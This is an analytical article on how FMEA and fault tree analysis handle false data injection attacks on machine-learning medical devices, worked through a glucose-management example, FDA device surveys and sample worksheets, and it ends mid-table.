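# The limits of fault tree analysis and FMEA for securing machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

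## The analyst's task and the two classical methods

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA) to work out, before a system goes into service, how it could fail and what the consequences would be. Both methods grew out of American military and aerospace work between the 1940s and the 1960s and later spread to nuclear power, road vehicles and medical devices. At the time, engineers worried mainly about parts breaking, such as a relay sticking or a valve leaking. Many systems today contain software trained on data, which takes its inputs from sensors and phones made by other companies. An attacker who compromises one of those sensors can send the software false readings, and someone can get hurt even though every part is working.

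The security analyst at a company that makes such a medical device has to show, before the device goes on sale, that no plausible attack on anything it exchanges data with can make its model harm a patient. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, call this work pre-market security risk assessment, which means finding a device's security risks, judging their severity and reducing them before a regulator approves it. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by December 2024 had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices with machine learning. Testing alone can't rule out every plausible attack, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of trying. The analyst therefore needs a systematic method for listing what could go wrong, so that another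 person can check the list for gaps.

### The glucose system

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a blood glucose management system for people with diabetes ("the glucose system" from here on) that illustrates the difficulty. A wearable sensor measures the patient's glucose at regular intervals and sends the readings over Bluetooth to a phone app. The app passes them to a prediction model on a cloud server, which uses recent readings, meals and insulin doses to estimate the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The system calculates an insulin dose from that estimate, and the app either displays the dose or sends it to the patient's wearable pump. Elnawawy and colleagues count glucose below 70 to 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as low, 80 to 125 as normal, and anything above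 125 in a fasting patient, or above 180 two hours after a meal, as high. Insulin lowers glucose, so a patient with high glucose may need it. If glucose is already low, a large dose can reduce it so far that the brain, which runs mostly on glucose, begins to fail, causing confusion, then seizures and coma, and in some patients death.

The system is something of a composite. Mitra and colleagues note that the automated insulin pumps on sale when they wrote did not use machine learning, although several ran predictive control algorithms to which designers expect to add it. Apps that use machine learning to recommend a dose, such as d-Nav, already had FDA authorisation. No one had reported a real attack on a glucose system when Elnawawy and colleagues published their simulation of one. They took recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes, used a public prediction model in place of a commercial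 one whose design is confidential, and altered only the sensor readings. In many cases the model then predicted high glucose for patients whose true level was normal or low. This makes the attack plausible but doesn't show how often anyone could carry it out on a patient.

The prediction model is the system's *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. A *misprediction* is an output of a learned component that is wrong enough to matter for the decision it feeds. If the model predicts 210 mg/dL when the true figure is 65, that is a misprediction. A prediction of 118 when the true figure is 112 is an error but not a misprediction, because the dose would hardly change.

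A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to injury, and *harm* is the injury itself. An insulin pump that has been ordered to deliver a large dose to a patient with low glucose is in a hazardous state. Harm follows only if the pump delivers the insulin and nothing intervenes. The patient may distrust the glucose reading, for example, or feel shaky and eat something. Identifying a hazard therefore does not establish how severe the harm would be.

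A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a flaw in the sensor's Bluetooth link or firmware (built-in software). *False data injection* is an attack that alters the inputs a model receives while it is in use. (Attackers can also corrupt the data from which a model learns, which is a different, slower attack.) Mitra and colleagues concentrate on false data injection because they consider it the easiest attack on a model to execute and the hardest to detect. The attacker does not need to touch the model. In Elnawawy and colleagues' scenario, the attack works through the sensor or its radio link, even though the pump has no known flaw that the attacker can use and the cloud server is secure.

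Some evidence suggests that this concern extends beyond glucose. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 authorised devices, including heart-rhythm analysers, endoscopy software and a monitor for spinal surgery, and judged 11 to be vulnerable to false data injection. They matched published attacks on each type of model with known vulnerabilities in the surrounding equipment, and for many devices they had to guess which type of model the manufacturer used. An attack on these 11 devices therefore looks feasible on paper, but the researchers did not carry one out. Bad input is also a common problem without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of FDA adverse event reports in which problems with data acquisition accounted for over 80% of the events involving devices with machine learning.

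### Where the two methods came from

Fault tree analysis began in the early 1960s, when the US Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman nuclear missile was to launch without an order. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which dates from about 1963, credits the idea to a launch control study that Bell Telephone Laboratories finished in September 1962. Ericson (1999) names the inventors as H. Watson and A. Mearns and dates its start to 1961. Boeing's sample tree has "inadvertent launch" at the top and three branches under it. In the first, a fault starts the proper launch sequence. In the second, random failures open the silo and fire the engine without the sequence running. In the third, random failures complete the early steps unnoticed, and a fault then lets the system enter the sequence halfway through.

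Other industries adopted the method after accidents. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up numerical risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* followed in 1981. NASA had dropped numerical risk estimates after an early estimate gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

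The origin of FMEA is less clear. Training courses usually trace it to a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, of 9 November 1949, but the document is hard to find. Jimmy123, in *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, asked who had ever seen it. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide for the US military, instead credits NASA with inventing FMEA. (FMECA is FMEA plus a ranking of the failures by how much they matter.) The history is well documented from SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) onward. A US military standard for ships followed in 1974. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced it and covered military equipment in general.

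In an FMEA, the analyst starts from a part and asks how it could fail and what would follow. The Department of Defense has the analyst record the effect on the item itself, on the next level up, and on the system as a whole. For example, if a glucose sensor reads too high, the app passes on a wrong number, the model mispredicts, and the pump delivers too much insulin. The analyst enters the results in a table with one row for each way of failing.

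Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. The analyst names the event, such as "the pump delivers insulin to a patient with low glucose", asks what could cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until the remaining causes need no further explanation. The aim, according to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, is to find "all realistic ways" in which the event can occur. Because FMEA starts with a failure and looks for its effects, an engineer with time for both methods will usually use both. An FMEA also provides data for building fault trees, according to the Reliability Analysis Center.

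The founding documents also contain assumptions that matter when someone attacks the system. One of Boeing's ground rules for the Minuteman trees was that failures occur at random. Another took the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated" as the baseline. An attacker does not act at random, and one who inserts a device between the sensor and the phone changes how the system is connected. In 1980, the Department of Defense stated that its FMEA standard did not apply to software.

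The work was also organised differently. Seven companies, from the makers of the rocket motors to the makers of the electronics, drew fault trees for their own equipment, and one integrating contractor had the authority to demand those trees, check that they fitted together and merge them. The maker of a glucose app has no such authority. Dreamed Advisor Pro, the app that Elnawawy and colleagues take as their model, works with nine continuous glucose monitors from different manufacturers and with any approved conventional glucose meter, and none of those manufacturers is obliged to give the app's maker a fault tree.

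Still, these were rules for particular programmes, and an analyst can build a table of failures or a tree of causes without following them. Much of the disagreement about the two methods is over how much an analyst can change and still be using the same method.

### One claim, three versions

Mitra and colleagues argue that current security assessment methods concentrate on weaknesses in algorithms, hardware, software and firmware. They write that these methods "often overlook" the weaknesses of the learned model itself, how an attacker can reach those weaknesses by first breaking into a neighbouring device, and how the resulting mispredictions affect patients. They mention FMEA and fault trees among the existing methods but do not try either one on a device.

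The claim that a method overlooks something can mean that an analyst using it misses something for any of three reasons. The notation may have no way to express it. The notation may express it so poorly that the analyst draws the wrong conclusion, or none. Or the notation may be adequate, but the analyst never thought to look beyond the company's own product. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

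On the first version, FMEA and fault trees *cannot represent* false data injection through a connected device, and an analyst should put them aside for this purpose. The best argument for this comes from work on cars. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods treat an accident as the end of a chain of component failures, even though the components in a connected vehicle can interact dangerously when none of them has failed. False data injection over a radio link looks like such a case, since the sensor measures correctly, the app forwards what it receives and the model computes as it should. But the methods' definitions are broader than this argument suggests. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* allows the events in a tree to be hardware failures, human errors, software errors "or any other pertinent events",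 and "an attacker replaces the reading" would seem to qualify. Even the 1980 military standard has a companion procedure for damage by hostile weapons, which defines "threat mechanism", although it was meant for physical damage to equipment, which a false reading does not cause. This version is the easiest to refute, because a single tree or table that states the attack correctly would be enough.

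The second version is that the methods represent such attacks badly. Elnawawy and colleagues come close to it when they write that FMEA could cover the glucose meter or the phone individually but gives no insight into how a vulnerability spreads through the system or affects the model's predictions. Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the standard procedure, which requires the analyst to trace every failure to its effect on the whole system. A narrower complaint still holds. The analyst may be unable to fill in the table's column for the final effect, because nobody can tell from a list of parts what a trained model will output after two hours of false readings.

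Elnawawy and colleagues also describe a pair of flaws that is hard to record in a table with one row per failure. One lets an attacker change the readings of a glucose meter, and the other lets the attacker read, but not change, the data on the patient's phone. The phone's flaw looks minor on its own, but it is serious in combination with the first because meal times and recent doses help the attacker invent readings that the system will accept as physiologically possible. They did not assess fault trees, which are designed to combine events, so their criticism of FMEA does not automatically apply to them. Fault trees have a different weakness, because their probabilities usually describe random failure and it is unclear what probability to assign to a person's decision to do harm. Settling the second version requires running several methods on the same system and comparing what each group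 of analysts finds, what they miss and how long they take.

The third version is that analysts do not use the methods that way. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries that manufacturers file with the FDA and found that for over 65% of devices with machine learning, the manufacturer either described no method of security assessment or used an inadequate one. No summary mentioned security risk assessment until 2014, though mentions have since become more common. Elnawawy and colleagues report that the makers of IDx-DR, software that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, assessed the software for several kinds of security risk but left out the camera that supplies its images, which comes with a Windows 7 computer that has known vulnerabilities. Public summaries contain little detail, and a company may do much more than it publishes, so these figures are better evidence about disclosure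 than about what analysts do.

The complaint dates back to at least 1980, when the Department of Defense wrote in the foreword to its standard that the greatest criticism of FMECA had probably been its limited use in improving designs. The department blamed analyses that were done too late and in isolation from the design work. If late, isolated analysis is the main problem, a new method will not fix it. Mitra and colleagues favour STPA-Sec, in which the analyst looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts, but a company that leaves the camera out of its fault tree can leave it out of an STPA-Sec diagram just as easily.

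## Drawing the whole system, including devices made by others

An analyst who leaves a device out of the drawing will not find the attacks that come through it, whichever method they use next, so the first step is to decide where the system ends. The drawing needs to include the *peripheral devices*, meaning any sensor, phone, camera, server or pump that feeds the learned component or acts on its output, even though other companies make most of them. For example, the maker of the glucose app might draw only the app and the prediction model, because those are the parts it sells, and so miss false data injection, which starts outside both.

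### The glucose system, part by part

The table follows the data from the patient's body to the model and back. It combines the system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe with some variants that Mitra and colleagues found in similar products.

| Part | What it passes on | Link | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor or meter | Glucose readings | Usually Bluetooth to the phone; in some systems a USB cable, or Wi-Fi to a separate cloud server | Sensor or meter company |
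| Smartwatch | Physiological data such as heart rate | Wireless link to the phone | Watch company |
| Patient | Meals, carbohydrates, insulin doses, some glucose readings | Typed into the app | – |
| Phone and its operating system | Everything the app sends and receives | Home Wi-Fi or mobile network, then the Internet | Phone company |
| Home router | Everything the phone sends over Wi-Fi | Internet | Router company |
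| App | Readings and typed entries to the model; the dose to the patient or pump | Internet; wireless link to the pump | App company |
| Prediction model | Predicted glucose, from which the system calculates a dose | Internet | App company, on a cloud server |
| Insulin pump | Insulin | Into the patient's body | Pump company |

No company in the table sells the whole system. The patient assembles it after purchase by installing the app on a phone and connecting a meter, a watch and a pump. Two systems with the same app may have different weak points, one in the phone and the other in the meter.

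A single product can need more than one drawing. According to Mitra and colleagues, the model in d-Nav, the insulin-dosing app, can run on the patient's phone or on a cloud server. On the phone, the model gets its data from another program on the same device. On a server, the data crosses the Internet first, which gives an attacker more places to intercept it.

The analyst should also mark data that an attacker could read but not change, such as the meal times on the phone and the commands to the insulin pump. Elnawawy and colleagues rate read access to the pump as low risk for the pump alone but high risk for the glucose system, because an attacker who sees the commands can craft false readings that succeed more often with the same number of changes or fewer.

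### Software sold alone and software sold with hardware

Regulators distinguish between two kinds of product. *Software as a medical device* runs on a general-purpose computer or phone that the customer already owns, as d-Nav does. *Software in a medical device* comes with hardware from the same company, as with GI Genius, which looks for abnormal tissue in endoscope video. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that software sold alone is exposed to more kinds of attack because customers run it on many combinations of hardware and operating system.

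The number of combinations grows quickly as a product supports more devices. Dreamed Advisor Pro is compatible with nine glucose monitors. If it also supported four pumps and 20 combinations of phone and operating system (both numbers are invented), patients could assemble 9 × 4 × 20 = 720 different systems, and supporting one more monitor would add another 80.

If an attack needs only one weak device, the analyst can check the 9 + 4 + 20 = 33 items one at a time instead of examining all 720 combinations. The combinations matter when an attack needs two flaws together, such as one in the meter and one in the phone. Elnawawy and colleagues found a flaw that affects only Medtronic heart monitors, and an attack that works on all cameras sensitive to infrared light, whatever their brand.

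The number of combinations is likely to grow. The FDA has a framework for pumps, glucose sensors and dosing controllers that can work with parts from other companies. Mitra and colleagues list seven authorised systems for automated insulin delivery, five of which use parts that the FDA has designated as interoperable. One of the seven, Twiist, authorised in April 2025, combines a Deka pump, a FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensor and a controller from Tidepool.

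To find out what is inside all these devices, Mitra and colleagues use two questionnaires. In the first, the maker of the product with the learned component states what a peripheral must do to be compatible, for example whether it must send its readings by Bluetooth or by USB cable. The analyst then looks up every product on the market that qualifies. The second questionnaire asks about each device:

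- how people enter and check data,
- which communication protocol and version the device uses, and whether it encrypts the data,
- whether electromagnetic radiation can disturb it,
- which firmware, hardware, operating system and outside software libraries it depends on.

Mitra and colleagues expect an analyst inside the company to get the answers easily from the company's designers. That is plausible for the company's own software, but the designers may know very little about the firmware in a sensor made by another company.

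### Two surveys of authorised devices

Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of the 521 devices with machine learning that the FDA had authorised by late 2022. They wanted at least one from each of the FDA's 15 medical fields, but each device needed enough public information to analyse, which ruled out dentistry and haematology. They also looked for different kinds of diagnosis or treatment within a field, and for both hospital and home devices. Half of the 20 were software sold alone and half were software sold with hardware. The sample is broad but not random, so its proportions may not hold for all 521 devices.

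For each device, they first looked for the type of model in the summary the manufacturer had filed with the FDA, then on the manufacturer's website. For six of the 20 devices, neither source named it, so they guessed from published research on the same task. They then searched for published attacks on that type of model. Finally, they listed compatible peripherals and searched research papers and two public databases for known weaknesses. The databases were the US National Vulnerability Database and the CVE catalogue, in which each record describes one known software or hardware vulnerability.

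According to their table, nine of the 20 devices could connect to a peripheral with at least one known weakness. Six of those nine were software sold without hardware, which fits the argument about exposure, though the numbers are small. The search found no weakness in the peripheral sensors for four devices, and the remaining seven used no sensor from another company. All seven came with their own hardware, but five still connected to the Internet, so the makers of those five could not draw the system boundary at the casing either.

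The later table by Mitra and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, covers 15 devices, 12 of which were in the earlier survey, and is the source of their count of 11 devices open to false data injection. That count depends heavily on where the researchers looked. In 2024 they found no weakness in the peripheral sensors of d-Nav or of WellDoc BlueStar, a diabetes management app. The 2025 table lists the Android operating system as an entry point for d-Nav and the interface to a cloud service as one for WellDoc BlueStar. There is no sign in either table that the products had changed, so the researchers seem to have looked beyond the sensors.

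The two tables also list different types of model for roughly half of the devices they share. For example, the 2024 table lists d-Nav as using two kinds of neural network, while the 2025 table lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The listing for BrainScope, which assesses head injuries, changes from a pair of neural networks to logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. The attack that the 2024 table cites for WellDoc BlueStar also doesn't match the device. The app processes numbers, but the cited paper is about software that reads images of the retina.

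These discrepancies weaken the claim that a published attack would work on a particular product. They matter less for the drawing, because a false glucose reading takes the same route from the meter to the model whatever type of model it is.

### The camera outside the boundary

IDx-DR, the eye-disease software, shows where a gap can remain after a company examines its own product. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the summary that the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, filed with the FDA in 2022. A clinic takes two photographs of each eye with a retinal camera attached to a computer. A program on that computer sends the images to a web service in a secure data centre. Analysis software on servers in the same data centre checks them for signs of disease, and the result goes back to the clinic.

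According to the summary, the company's security work covered the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, as well as malware and attacks that overload the service. The web service handles most of the security, but the images start out on the clinic's computer. Suppose malware there replaces a photograph of a diseased retina with one of a healthy retina before the program sends it. Even if the connection to the data centre is secure and the analysis software works correctly, the clinic will receive advice to screen the patient again in 12 months, and in that time the patient may lose vision that treatment could have saved.

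Elnawawy and colleagues had this kind of attack in mind when they criticised the company for leaving out the camera. However, they misidentify the camera as the Topcon NW200, which came with a Windows 7 computer. The FDA document that sets out the approved use of this version names the Topcon NW400, and Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* for its retinal software, LumineticsCore, tells users not to submit images from any other camera. An analyst would have to find out which operating system the computer attached to an NW400 runs.

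The Windows 7 flaw is also harder to exploit than the survey implies. Elnawawy and colleagues describe it as exploitable over the Internet. JVN's *Windows 7 may insecurely load Dynamic Link Libraries* (2019), a notice in a Japanese catalogue of vulnerabilities, reports that Windows 7 may run malicious code if someone places a specially crafted file in the same folder as a program. Microsoft did not plan to release a fix. JVNDB's entry of the same title classes the attack as local and as requiring some action by a user. An attacker would therefore need to get the file onto the clinic's computer first.

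The criticism of the boundary still holds after these corrections. Digital Diagnostics assessed how hardware features affect the software's performance and set minimum specifications for the images. The accuracy analysis therefore covered the imaging equipment, but the public summary does not show that the security analysis did. Topcon had obtained its own FDA clearance for the NW400 in 2014. When each product is cleared separately, both companies can easily overlook the clinic's computer that connects the two products.

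Restricting the software to one camera at least limits the number of configurations. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS, software for the same task, for use with two cameras, the Topcon NW400 and the Optomed Aurora, so anyone analyzing that system has to examine two sources of images.

### What incident reports add

An analyst can use reports of past failures to identify which parts of the drawn system tend to cause problems. The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The reports in the studies below concern malfunctions and mistakes, not attacks, so the analyst cannot use them to estimate how often anyone injects false data.

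The study that Mitra and colleagues cite for the share of data problems covered 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021. In 218 of them (82%), the main problem was in how the device acquired its data. In 203 of those 218 cases the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical failure, so the 82% figure is only weak support for the concern about false inputs. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Only 15 reports involved data that reached the device but contained errors, which is the closest accidental equivalent of false data injection.

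The same study found that mistakes in using a device were rare but more often harmful. They accounted for 18 of the 266 reports, and 10 of those 18 described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems. Reports of use mistakes were therefore about four times as likely to describe harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In one case, a user gave a patient the insulin that a dosing program recommended but not the carbohydrate that should have gone with it, and the patient's glucose fell too low. The patient and the clinician therefore belong in the drawing along with the devices.

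Mitra and colleagues later counted more than 1,460 reports for 2015 to 2024. The periods overlap, so the two totals cannot be added. About 92% of the reports in the later count described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Around 61% of the reported problems were poor-quality or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed findings.

None of these totals gives a failure rate. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a system that identifies microorganisms, with 319, and the Dario glucose monitoring system, with 275. These counts do not show that the two products are the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and a diligent manufacturer may report more. Both deaths in the data were of Dario users, but neither report linked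 the death to the device. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional.

Recall figures have a similar limitation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024. The rate was 12.1% for software combined with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. This difference does not necessarily contradict the argument that software sold alone is more exposed, because hardware can break in ways that software cannot, and a fault in a patient's phone would not normally lead to a recall of the app. Exclusions also leave gaps in the data. Ren and colleagues excluded safety notices that concerned only accessories, and the study of 266 reports excluded devices that only supply data to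 a separate model, most commonly glucose meters.

Individual recalls are more useful than the totals for checking a drawing. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall affecting more than 126,000 units, in which Dario's Android app could record the same glucose reading twice. In another, a company recalled heart monitors because nobody had validated their connection to the phone software. A third concerned a possible security flaw in the remote controllers of insulin pumps, which had more than 90,000 users. The glucose system table above doesn't include a remote controller. If the patient's pump works with one, the analyst needs to add it, because an attacker could use it to reach the pump without going through the model.

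### Signs of a boundary drawn too tightly

One sign of an incomplete drawing is an input with no source shown. If an arrow labelled "glucose reading" enters the app from the edge of the page, the analyst has assumed that the reading is true and has left out every device that could have changed it. Another sign is that every box is the company's own product. The drawing should also match the user manual. If the manual lists nine compatible sensors and the drawing shows one, somebody needs to explain why the other eight would behave the same way.

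The analyst can also compare the security analysis with the accuracy tests. A device that appears only in the accuracy tests, as the camera seems to have done for IDx-DR, was probably left outside the system boundary by mistake. Household equipment is also easy to forget, because people rarely think of a home router as part of a medical device.

The drawing still has to stop somewhere, because a router connects the patient's home to the whole Internet. An analyst can't examine a phone that goes on sale next year, but can include a box for it in the drawing, write down what the company assumes about it, and treat any data passing through it as possibly chosen by an attacker. The maker of an app that accepts any approved glucose meter should treat every reading this way, because patients will connect meters that didn't exist when the drawing was made.

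## Running an FMEA on the glucose system

Once the drawing is finished, the analyst can begin the FMEA. Engineers call its table a worksheet, and each way of failing a *failure mode*. In each row the analyst writes down:

- the local effect, which is what happens at the part itself,
- the effect on the whole system,
- the cause,
- the controls, meaning anything already in place that would prevent the failure or reveal it.

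The analyst then gives the row three scores from 1 to 10. *Occurrence* (O) rates how often the failure happens, and *severity* (S) rates how bad the result is. *Detection* (D) rates how hard it is to notice the failure before it does damage, so a high score is bad on all three scales. The three scores are multiplied to give the risk priority number (RPN), and the team deals with the highest RPNs first.

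A team needs to agree on what the scores mean. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, worked through an FMEA of a hospital process in which a model analyses scans, for example to find tumours. They borrowed a scale from radiotherapy. An occurrence score of 1 means that the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a 10 means more than 5%. A detection score of 1 means that the chance of the failure going unnoticed is less than 0.01%, and a 10 means more than 20%. They recommend that people from several professions settle the scores together. In the first round they ignore the clinic's existing checks, so that those checks don't bias the result.

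### A worksheet with three rows

This worksheet covers three failure modes of the glucose system. The scores are illustrative and do not come from a real device.

| Part and failure mode | Cause | Local effect | Effect on the system | Controls | O × S × D = RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor drifts and reads too high | Ageing sensor | Wrong reading goes to the app | Prediction and dose both somewhat too high | Patient compares with a finger-prick test | 4 × 7 × 3 = 84 |
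| Another app can read meals and doses on the phone | Permissions too broad | Private data leaks | None on the dose | Phone's permission settings | 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 |
| Model predicts high glucose when glucose is low | Inputs unlike the training data | Wrong prediction | Pump delivers insulin to a patient with low glucose | Limit on the size of a single dose | 3 × 9 × 8 = 216 |

The misprediction ranks first, sensor drift second and the phone last. A company with a limited budget would work on the model, perhaps improve the sensor check, and do nothing about the phone.

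This order is sensible for ordinary failures. Old sensors drift, patients can catch the drift with a finger-prick test, and another app reading a patient's meal records does not cause a wrong dose.

### What the phone row leaves out

The phone data leak in the second row, though it looks harmless, helps an attacker who can also alter glucose readings. In the attack simulated by Elnawawy and colleagues, software looked for a series of changes to the readings that would push the model's prediction towards high glucose. To rank the candidates, it needed the model's other inputs, such as the latest insulin dose, which an attacker could read from a compromised phone.

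An analyst who knows this could give the phone row the severity of the worst outcome it contributes to. The row would then score 4 × 9 × 5 = 180 and move from last place to second. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent, giving unauthorised access to clinical data a severity of about 9, partly because it can lead to wrong clinical decisions.

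Almost any flaw in the glucose system would help some attacker. If the analyst gives every such row a 9, they can no longer use the severity column to decide which flaws to fix first. Scoring pairs of flaws would be more accurate, but a worksheet with 40 rows has 780 possible pairs, and most of them are harmless. A standard worksheet also has no place for pairs, because the analyst scores each row on its own.

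Elnawawy and colleagues report results only for an attacker who can read the phone's data, so they do not show how much that access helps. An attacker who simply sent high readings, without seeing the data, might also succeed fairly often. The phone row's severity should be higher than 2, but nobody has measured how much higher.

### Occurrence when the cause is a person

To give an occurrence score, the analyst has to assume that the failure happens at a fairly steady rate. Waseem and colleagues define occurrence as the estimated frequency "under normal operating conditions". *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare*, a 2025 article that recommends FMECA for AI in healthcare, describes the method as based on the premise that some errors are inevitable and may occur "with certain probabilities". The assumption works well for sensor drift. If 2% of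 last year's sensors drifted, about 2% of this year's probably will too, unless the manufacturer changes something.

Deliberate attacks don't fit this pattern. Mercolli and colleagues gave their model's lack of robustness an occurrence score of 3 because they did not expect anyone to craft inputs to fool it. That may be reasonable inside a hospital, but it leaves deliberate attacks out of the score.

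Including attacks would raise the misprediction row's risk priority number from 216 to 10 × 9 × 8 = 720. In the simulation by Elnawawy and colleagues, attacks that made the model predict high glucose when glucose was low succeeded 28% to 100% of the time, depending on the patient and on whether the patient had recently eaten. The radiotherapy scale assigns an occurrence score of 10 to any rate above 5%.

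The 3 is defensible for a patient whom nobody is attacking, and the 10 is defensible for a patient under attack. Averaging over all patients doesn't settle which score to use. If an attacker targets one patient in 100,000 (an invented figure), the average barely changes, but that patient is very likely to receive a dangerous dose recommendation.

An attacker can also choose when to attack. The simulated attack worked more often on fasting patients than on those who had just eaten, because a false reading only had to exceed 125 mg/dL instead of 180. Someone who can see meal times on the phone could wait until the patient has gone several hours without food. When a sensor starts to drift, however, does not depend on when the patient last ate.

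Recall records help little in setting the score because they give no failure rate. Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices and found reports of incorrect or unexpected output for 10 recalled ones, but they did not find how often those 10 were wrong.

### Attack tools that improve after the scoring

An occurrence score can also go out of date while the device is still on sale. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete unaided, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either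 trend predicted.

The length of task grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, and almost threefold if it doubles every eight. Medical devices stay in use for years, so the growth matters more than its exact rate. By the time the company withdraws the product, an ordinary criminal with a good model may need only an afternoon for an attack that took a skilled specialist several weeks when the analyst filled in the worksheet.

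More recent evidence supports this. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

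The analyst cannot get an occurrence score for the glucose system from any of this. AISI tested the models on computer networks and self-contained security exercises, not on a Bluetooth glucose sensor. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits of the December test: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there was no human security team to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

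An analyst who writes "4" in the occurrence column for an attack should also write the date and the attacker's assumed skills and tools next to it. Mercolli and colleagues similarly want each company that sells medical models to publish its *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because a claim that a model resists attack means little without one.

### A misprediction with nothing broken

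False data injection doesn't require any part to break, so an analyst who goes through the parts looking for broken ones may find nothing to record.

Mercolli and colleagues trained a model to outline the liver on CT scans, using data from 131 patients. It did well on test images, scoring 0.857 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. They then altered one image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, choosing the change to each pixel to increase the model's error. The outline became clearly worse, although the software was running exactly as before.

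They needed full access to the model to calculate that change, and an outside attacker would rarely have such access. But they also point out that an altered input designed for one model often fools others, so an attacker might design the input using a substitute model.

Their worksheet lists three possible causes of a faulty prediction. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, an improper input 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and a non-robust model 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The improper input gets a low detection score because they have in mind data the model was never meant for, and they expect someone to spot the strange result fairly easily. A false glucose reading of 190 mg/dL, however, is the kind of data the model was designed for, even though it isn't this patient's glucose. If it is as serious and as hard to notice as the non-robust model, the improper-input row scores 2 × 8 × 10 = 160.

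So the worksheet can include a misprediction even when no part has broken, as this example and the third row of the glucose worksheet show. The cause the analyst writes down matters more. Writing "inputs unlike the training data" would lead the company to collect more varied data and retrain the model, which would do little to stop an attacker on the Bluetooth link.

### Errors that someone is hiding

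The detection score for sensor drift is low because the patient can compare the sensor with a finger-prick test. Mispredictions are harder to notice, even when nobody is hiding them, and a patient at home may have no doctor checking for them. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, a 2026 review of AI in fertility clinics, contrasts obvious equipment failures with models that "fail silently" by giving confident but wrong answers. Elnawawy and colleagues add that healthy and unhealthy values vary widely between patients, even those with the same condition, so a doctor may not recognise an odd result.

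An attacker can make detection even harder by keeping the false readings within believable limits. In the simulation, false readings for fasting patients had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the patients' recorded data. An app that rejects only impossible values would have accepted all of them.

But a better check might have caught some. The limits that Elnawawy and colleagues describe apply to each reading separately, not to the change between readings. The sensor in their data took a reading about every five minutes, and a jump from 65 to 190 mg/dL in that time should look suspicious. An app that checked for such jumps would deserve a lower detection score against a careless attacker, but probably not against one who raised the readings gradually.

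The digital health FMEA by Waseem and colleagues shows how a detection score can push an attack down the ranking. Their study combined a review of published work with expert opinion, and it included attacks. They list five risks to clinical data, with these approximate scores (the products are calculated here from their scores):

| Risk to clinical data | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 9 | 8 | 6 | 432 |
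| Data corruption | 8 | 6 | 8 | 384 |
| Incorrect data entry | 8 | 6 | 5 | 240 |
| Transmission errors | 8 | 7 | 4 | 224 |
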